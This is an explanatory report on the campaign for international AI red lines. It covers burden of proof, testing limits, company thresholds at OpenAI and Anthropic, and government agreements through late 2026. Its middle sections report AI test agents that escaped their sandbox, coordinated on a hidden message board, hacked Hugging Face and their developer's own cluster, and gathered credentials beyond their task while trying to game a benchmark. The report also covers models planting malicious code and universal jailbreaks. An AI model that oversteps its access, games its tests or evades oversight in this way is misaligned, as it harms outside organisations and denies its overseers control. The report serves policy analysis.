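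AI systems had already passed some of the suggested milestones. Some participants counted success in mathematics competitions as a sign that automated research was coming. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same summer as the interviews, but people remained in charge of AI research. If governments had made that result a red line, they would have had to either stop a system that was good at mathematics or admit that the line was in the wrong place.

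The early threshold that Raman and colleagues recommend only partly addresses this. It makes a concrete test less likely to miss a dangerous system, but it also catches more harmless ones. Several interviewees thought it would catch too many, and one, at a leading company, expected that any threshold set now would look "pretty silly" later. Another described the opposite risk, that a line drawn too late is useless when people need it.

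A line can also be hard to police. One company researcher thought getting people to prove they were following the rules would be "a nightmare", and some participants believed enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Defining self-improvement adds to the difficulty. Interviewees noted that even a compiler, which automatically rewrites code to run faster, performs a kind of self-improvement.

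Five of the 25 participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and what models they were using internally. Red lines would also depend on such reports, because no inspector could enforce a line on a system whose existence the company had not reported. Seventeen participants expected companies to reserve their best research systems increasingly for internal or government use. Governments could require reports first and draw lines later, when they knew more, but they would then risk drawing them too late.

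The interviews are better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is, because the participants were not a random sample and most of the people invited declined. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which is looser than a prohibition, so some participants may have been objecting to a different kind of rule from the one the Global Call's organisers have in mind.

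### Who has to prove it

Like the Beijing scientists, the campaign's contributors put the burden of proof on developers, so regulators don't have to catch a system crossing the line. The contributors take nuclear regulation as their model.

Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe how nuclear regulators set the standards operators must meet. The American regulator limits the chance of core damage to one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material to one in a million. In a country with 100 reactors, the core damage limit allows about one damaged core a century. France's core damage limit is ten times stricter. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set their own thresholds and check their own compliance.

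Nuclear operators can supply such proof because engineers know how a plant is put together. They list the ways pumps, valves and people can fail, estimate the probability of each failure and combine the estimates. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to a 1975 study for the American regulator. It works when people can list the possible failures in advance, which they cannot do for a general-purpose AI system that millions use for different things.

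Asked whether developers of current large language models could prove that their systems will stay within a red line, the campaign's contributors answer "probably they cannot". One reason is that nobody can trace in detail why such a model produces a given output. The other is that a proper analysis would probably show that the model would cross the line. Language models learn by imitating what people have written, and people try to preserve themselves and sometimes deceive others, so a model that imitates them well may do the same.

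Testing can't make up for the lack of understanding. If a system behaves well in all of N independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and for one in a million, about three million. Even then, the result applies only if the trials resemble real use, and people who want to misuse a model search for requests that work rather than picking them at random.

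Testers who look for a request that gets past a model's protections usually find one. UK AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it had tested. Developers have made this harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to break the protections against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is an improvement, but it does not prove that no request will succeed.

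The contributors argue that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can show, even if no developer can meet the standard. They say that people should not have to accept a substantial risk of extinction because companies don't understand their own products, and that a developer who cannot show its system is safe should design a different kind of system whose safety people can verify.

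Nuclear regulation is a clearer precedent for who should carry the burden of proof than for how high the standard should be. British nuclear regulators rely less on numerical limits and instead ask operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. Under that rule, the required level of safety depends partly on what operators can do. Operators also did not always have to prove a number before they switched on a reactor, since commercial reactors had been running for almost two decades by the time of the 1975 study of accident probabilities.

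The experts in the 2024 survey agreed that there should be a level of risk that is unacceptable (1.25), and that below it companies should keep reducing risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). A red line would correspond to that unacceptable level. But the experts were evenly divided on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically stop a model's release, mainly because they did not trust current estimates of risk.

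Applied strictly, the campaign's rule would stop companies from releasing today's large language models, because their developers can't provide the proof. People who think there is a substantial chance of extinction will see that inability as the best reason to stop the developers, while people who think the danger is remote will see a ban on useful products that nobody has shown to be dangerous. Better tests would narrow this disagreement, but the two sides would also have to agree on how much to give up while waiting for them.

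Developers can come closer to proving that a model is too weak to carry out a forbidden action, because this doesn't require predicting how it will behave. Tests such as RepliBench can support the claim. For self-replication, scores have risen since 2023, so developers can make this argument for fewer of the most advanced models.

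## Have AI systems already crossed any of the proposed lines?

AI systems have probably crossed two of the Beijing lines. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. That fits what the ban on power seeking prohibits. It also fits the ban on damaging cyberattacks, if that ban limits what a system is able to do. OpenAI's own threshold for cyberattack, which the campaign's organisers cite as a red line already in operation, delayed its next model by weeks but did not stop it. At Anthropic, people still approve the AI research that its model Claude does, though Claude leads a growing share of it.

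### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see their full abilities.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July they also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had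 used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among these. Most agents already had the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring system also checked how they had found them, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

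OpenAI could have noticed sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests, but the people leading the repair did not know how important the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts these among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

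### Comparing the break-in with the lines

The Beijing scientists wanted no system to be able to "autonomously execute" cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The July attack was autonomous in the relevant sense because nobody directed the agents to Hugging Face, although people chose the test and told them to break into the test software. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

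The harm is harder to classify. OpenAI described the stolen data as limited and reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, which seems to fall short of serious financial loss. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that securing the company's research systems had brought "great cost and delays". An inspector who counted repairs and lost research time might find a serious loss. The scientists didn't say whose losses count, or whether a developer's losses from its own system do.

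However, the line limits what a system can do, so the harm done in July is only part of the evidence. The agents could have destroyed or leaked far more with the access they had, and the damage stayed small largely because they were trying to get test answers. On this reading, AI systems have already crossed the line.

OpenAI could object that it had weakened the safeguards. Based on later tests, the company believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If an "AI system" means a model together with its safeguards, the version customers used may have complied. But IDAIS made no exception for systems under test, and anyone who stole a model's weights would also have the model without most of its safeguards.

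The power-seeking line is a clearer case, even though the word "unduly" makes it the vaguest of the five. It covers actions, and OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Inspectors might disagree about whether a sales agent gains undue power when its manager lets it set prices, but they are unlikely to disagree about these agents, because nobody had granted them the access or credentials.

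There is less evidence that the agents crossed the deception line, which covers systems that "consistently" mislead their designers about their ability to cross the other lines. OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening, but one team had seen the signs, and investigators could later read the agents' reasoning. Poor communication within the company explains the delay at least as well as deception does.

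The campaign's example red line on cyberattacks would probably not have applied. It would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers say the ban should at least cover autonomous attacks on well-protected infrastructure. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and OpenAI did not release the agents, which escaped from a test. If "release" means a developer's decision, the line does not cover an escape, which is presumably more alarming.

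Anthropic then found that its models had done something similar, and reported the breaches after OpenAI's disclosure (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). According to Anadolu Agency, three Anthropic models broke into three real organisations, in some cases as early as April, during tests that the company had set up wrongly. One of the models, Mythos 5, also put a malicious package into a public library of Python code (Gangwar, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, 2026). Anadolu reported that the package ran on 15 systems.

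The effects on fifteen systems are unlikely to amount to serious financial loss, and three breaches in faulty tests are weaker evidence of ability than the July attack. The breaches are better evidence about detection. If the earliest dates from April, Anthropic took about three months to find and disclose it. An international inspector who relied on companies to report violations would not have known about it during that time, because the company didn't know either.

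### OpenAI's halt at the critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. OpenAI may release a model that reaches High once its safeguards are good enough. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

A model is at the Critical level for cyberattack if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general instruction. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar figure is at least a hundred times the $1 billion in California's law.

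In the sentence the campaign quotes, OpenAI promised a halt at this level only until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Taken literally, the halt could end once the company had written the standards down. OpenAI presumably meant more than that, since other parts of the framework require the safeguards to work.

The first test came on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. The company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, of its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest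 planned run for longer but continued smaller training runs and evaluations under stricter rules.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, making it the first model the company had put there. In expert-led tests, Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it began rolling out the model on 3 September.

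OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous functions, at first allowing only a small group of testers to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow. The company also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get round its rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the rest, though OpenAI's other safeguards might catch some of them. In a test modelled on the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

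Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the promise began to apply. From 7 August until the end of the month, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. By the time the company said that the model was Critical, it also considered the safeguards adequate, so the halt was never in force while Astra was officially Critical. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach that level, and the company added many. But anyone who had read the campaign's quotation would have expected development to stop.

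In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the changes, so it had to apply the old rules to the first model that really tested them. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023.

OpenAI has no such halt for self-copying, even though it is the behaviour that testers can check most easily. The company treats a model's ability to survive, replicate and acquire resources by itself as a "research category", meaning it studies the danger but has set no threshold for it. If a model gained this ability, OpenAI plans to start tracking it formally.

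### Anthropic drops a pledge, then delays a model

The campaign's organisers also cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of red lines in use. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The organisers have updated their page since then, as it mentions a March 2026 report, but they still cite the policy.

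A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most advanced models will come from the rivals, and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic's condition makes a pause least likely when the race is close, which is when companies are under the most pressure to skip precautions. OpenAI's framework has a milder version of this idea. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

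Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused anyway. In an essay on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and stronger alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead.

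Anthropic, which had no pledge, delayed its next model, while OpenAI, which had one, released Astra at its critical level. Pledges still have some use, since OpenAI's thresholds obliged it to assess Astra against a published standard. Anthropic's delay shows that a company may pause without a rule if its leaders want to. But those leaders also decide how long the pause lasts, and a later chief executive, or the same one in a closer race, could decide differently.

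### Who leads the research

The lines on self-improvement depend on human approval, and Anthropic's figures show how much can change while people continue to give it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, estimating that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. The figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and "leading" research is a matter of judgement, but the error would have to be very large to account for the whole rise.

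None of this crosses the Beijing line as long as people approve the work and help with it. The rule is either met or broken, so a company complies whether its researchers do 99% of the work or do 5% and approve the rest. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%, but on paper Anthropic was no closer to a violation in August than in February.

Supervision can weaken in the same way. If a researcher spends 40 hours a week supervising one project that Claude leads, taking on ten such projects would leave four hours for each. The researcher would still explicitly approve every result, but would be much less likely to notice a mistake.

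Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it speeds up research so much that, for several months, a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace. The speed criterion would apply even to a company whose staff approved everything. But it is met only after the pace has lasted several months, and after three months at four weeks per generation, the company would already have built about three new generations.

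Anthropic is introducing a simpler rule. According to Gangwar, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. An auditor could check this from dates alone, which is much easier than judging whether approval was meaningful. The wait adds about 8% to the schedule if a new generation takes six months and 50% if it takes four weeks, so the rule has more effect as research speeds up. It gives people time to examine a model but doesn't require them to do any particular share of the research afterwards.

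### Are the lines holding?

The best evidence that the lines work is that companies have restricted their own AI development because of them. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account based partly on TechCrunch's reporting, links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was holding back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company had also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet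 access.

A defender of the thresholds could add that without them, OpenAI would have debated Astra's status privately. Because the company had published a definition of Critical, it had to explain publicly why Astra met that definition and what it had done in response.

It is hard to know how much credit the thresholds deserve for the slowdowns. OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities, but it described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. A company that had just accidentally attacked another company's servers would probably have paused even without a framework. The later delays were also at least partly responses to incidents.

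The argument is also about who decides. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee provides oversight. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

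Outside checks were narrow too. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, investigated the July attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the break-in at Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June or most of the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster.

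OpenAI added safeguards to Astra and waited a few weeks before releasing it, as a capability threshold requires, whereas a red line would have kept the model off the market.

OpenAI has since proposed something that sounds more like a limit. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather "never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Under the plan, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are enough before passing each level of capability, and the first level would depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. The limits could change as safeguards improve, so they are still thresholds.

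The proposed measures of capability are perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who signed the Global Call, accepts that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code.

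Altman and Brockman did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Their reason for having common rules was that the September pause had made OpenAI lose ground to competitors, and the company didn't know whether other laboratories were taking comparable precautions.

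## What have governments agreed, and why not more?

By the end of November 2026, a month before the Global Call's deadline, governments had reached no agreement that would meet it. Some have banned particular uses of AI, and the United States and China say that people must take part in certain military decisions. But no international agreement forbids building a model with a particular ability. Most of the year's diplomacy dealt with testing models, reporting accidents and helping poorer countries catch up.

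### What existed before 2026

The EU has gone furthest in law. Article 5 of its AI Act, in effect since February 2025, originally prohibited eight practices. Companies and public authorities may not use AI for social scoring, for predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime, or for reading the emotions of employees and pupils (except for medical or safety reasons). They also may not use it for manipulation that causes serious harm, or to build facial recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company that breaks one of these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

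Some bans on the list have exceptions. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, but a member state can let them use it to find a kidnapped child or prevent a terrorist attack. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, so it does not cover nuclear and autonomous weapons, the campaign's first examples.

The eight practices that the EU AI Act prohibits are all red lines on how AI is used. The European Commission can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It could use this power to stop a dangerous model, but it would have to judge each case because the Act does not list abilities that no model may have.

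The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Each country that joins must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty contains no list of prohibitions and leaves the decision to each government. It does not cover national defence. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council helped to negotiate it, none of them from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

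UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has much wider support but is not legally binding. All 193 member states adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time. It asks governments not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments report to UNESCO on what they have done to implement it.

The commitments that leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 come closest to a behaviour red line, because each company promised that "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own thresholds. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work out their own thresholds for severe risks. They mentioned models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They hoped to have proposals by the next summit, in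 Paris in February 2025. That summit produced no thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general declaration.

The Seoul ministers chose much the same dangers as the Beijing scientists had two months earlier. Governments had therefore already accepted in 2024 that these abilities might need a limit, but they did not say what the limit was.

In November 2024 in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was one sentence in the leaders' accounts of their meeting, with no legal status and no inspectors. It probably holds anyway, since neither government has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

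### The campaign's timetable in practice

The schedule the campaign's organisers hoped for slipped at the first step. The Delhi summit in February 2026 produced a voluntary declaration, mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, but no red lines.

The Geneva meeting in July was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. With so many newcomers, agreement on a list of prohibitions in a single meeting would have been surprising.

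The organisers had wanted a brief on red lines from the UN's new scientific panel. In its preliminary report in July, the panel warned about the difficulty of controlling AI, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. But the brief the panel published in November was about helping countries test AI systems in their own languages.

The clearest official support for red lines came on 7 September from Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked the countries that host AI development, or belong to its supply chains, to agree on what the technology should never be allowed to do. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful": a system that escapes its testing environment, and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being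 switched off. Türk treats these actions as proof that the system is too capable. By that standard, OpenAI's agents were too powerful in July, and better safeguards would not have made them acceptable.

Two weeks later, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That week, Norway and Finland published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 initial signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

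The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

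This statement is the closest a large group of governments has come to the Global Call, but it still falls some way short. The signatories did not name a threshold, and crossing one would lead to a meeting at which states could decide to stop the model or decide nothing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

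The campaign's organisers welcomed it. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society helped to write, reminded governments of the deadline and asked more of them to join the Norwegian and Finnish group. Its main request, however, was to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, "until it can be done safely", with a common threshold based on the limits that companies already set for themselves. A year earlier the same organisations had asked for prohibitions with no such condition. They may have concluded, as the IDAIS scientists apparently did in London, that governments would accept a threshold sooner than a ban.

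### Washington and Beijing

In September, President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described efforts to restrict the technology as part of a conspiracy. At the end of the month he nevertheless signed an accord with the heads of six technology companies. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* describes it as a voluntary code of conduct. The accord does not prohibit companies from building or selling any particular kind of system.

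The United States was more willing to talk to China. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in command of them. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted in mid-November that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working yet.

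Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent giving two versions of it in an American television interview the next day. In one, people should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin without a person involved.

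These are different rules. Software that chose a single truck as a target and fired on it without asking anyone would break the first rule but probably not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi had agreed on for nuclear weapons, since an officer who presses a button every time the software recommends it is involved. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's own account promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough.

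Even so, the two most important countries agree on this red line for AI use, and it covers more than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But it restricts only their own armed forces, and neither president has agreed to limit what an AI company may build.

### Paris and Bridgetown

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and AI companies together on 9 November to sign the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders had signed by 23 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the commitments. Developers will publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, let qualified independent experts examine the models, and build in ways to interrupt them. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm across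 borders. Both will help create a common framework for evaluating models, with non-sensitive results going into a public repository.

The Paris Call's commitment to build in ways to interrupt a model is close to one of the campaign's examples, a ban on systems that people cannot shut down. Under a ban, a developer that failed to build in such controls could not go on building the system, whereas under the Paris Call it would have broken a promise. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

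Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers had not planned to negotiate a text and left military uses off the agenda. At the end, Guterres asked UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters beforehand that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own systems for AI safety.

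The framework is therefore later and weaker than what the Global Call asked for. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to see it through. In a speech to the Security Council the next day, he still repeated that the UN should urgently negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). For the most advanced civilian models, he asked for common "baselines" and safeguards.

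None of the instruments below combines international agreement, clear prohibitions and robust enforcement, as the Global Call would require.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it prohibits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | None | Social scoring, mass surveillance | States report on themselves |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Models too risky by the company's own thresholds | Mostly the companies |
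| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding in the EU, with fines | Eight uses in the original list | Regulators in each country |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding on countries that ratify it | Nothing specific | A conference of the parties |
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Political | AI control of nuclear launch decisions | Nobody |
| White House accord (2026) | Voluntary | Nothing | Outside auditors |
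| Paris Call (2026) | Voluntary | Nothing | Independent evaluators |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | Political | Major military operations with no person involved | Not explained |

### Prohibitions in national law

Countries can set red lines through their own laws as well as through international talks. Schwab and colleagues mapped how far twenty middle powers have done this, recording both prohibitions and provisions on assessing the gravest risks, evaluating models, and reporting serious incidents.

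Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Most have bodies that can study advanced models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on its findings.

The prohibitions mostly cover uses of AI, while the international debate is mostly about its capabilities. Schwab and colleagues point out that when a law bans only a use, "enforcement waits on harm". For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety work, which the developer controls. A country that bans only the making of such images has to look for offenders after the images exist.

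These governments have a practical reason to regulate use. They can fine a local company that misuses a model, but they cannot license or tax a developer in California or Hangzhou. If Chile banned the development of self-copying AI, the ban would apply to almost nobody. Schwab and colleagues think countries can still close many gaps at home before there is international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit, for instance by giving their evaluation bodies real powers.

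### Why governments have not agreed to more

Governments have not agreed to more mainly because the United States does not want to limit its own companies. Two days after the Global Call's launch in 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Trump argued in September 2026 that new guardrails could cost the country its lead, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Bessent also makes a security argument, saying that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

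This position is more coherent than Trump's language about hoaxes suggests. If more capable models are the best defence against other models, slowing American developers makes the country less safe. But a lead over China gives no protection against American companies' own models, and in 2026 the best-documented attacks by AI agents acting without instructions came from those models during tests.

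Rivalry makes it hard for either country to stop even if its leaders want to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain one unit of safety if both sides kept to a limit, and would lose four if it kept to the limit while its rival secretly did not. If p is the probability that the rival cheats, joining is better than having no agreement only if (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 4, so p must be below 20%. A government that put the chance of cheating at one in four would refuse a limit it sincerely wanted, because it did not trust its rival enough.

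Inspection could reduce p, but the facts an inspector needs are mostly inside private companies. A Chatham House study that Schwab and colleagues cite lists this as one of the structural obstacles to global coordination, along with rivalry and weak international institutions. The United States and China are also unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their laboratories while they compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. The incident channel avoids the problem because each side reports on itself, so it will carry only the incidents that each side has noticed and is willing to admit.

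The Chatham House study predicted that coordination would become feasible only after an AI crisis that crossed borders. The July break-in was a mild test of this prediction. It had a quick effect, since the Norwegian and Finnish signatories cited such incidents two months later, but it led only to calls and voluntary pledges. A worse incident might produce more.

Many poorer countries have other priorities. Gill said high-income countries have about 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team may reasonably care more about getting one than about a rule on self-copying models. Participants at Bridgetown asked for shared regional pools of AI chips, and the summit's closing document asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in building AI capacity in the Global South. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told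 participants that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread faster in poorer countries.

Governments can support access to AI and also want limits on it. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted a "kill switch" for cutting off a company's models in an emergency, and would make it a condition of buying them. The switch would protect Barbados from a product it had bought, but not from an agent that broke in from somewhere else, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Small countries depend on rules that apply where the models are built to protect them from such attacks.

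The talks on autonomous weapons show that governments can struggle to agree on a red line even when it is fairly easy to explain and most countries want a treaty. They have discussed these weapons for well over a decade, but on 21 November a UN conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, and *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed to start them. Activists blamed the weaker result mainly on Russia, but also on the United States. Both countries are developing such weapons and want fewer restrictions.

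The forum's rules also make agreement harder. The conference belongs to a convention with 128 member countries, where decisions require consensus, so any one country can block a text. Even if each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, all 128 would accept it only about 28% of the time.

### Going ahead without the largest powers

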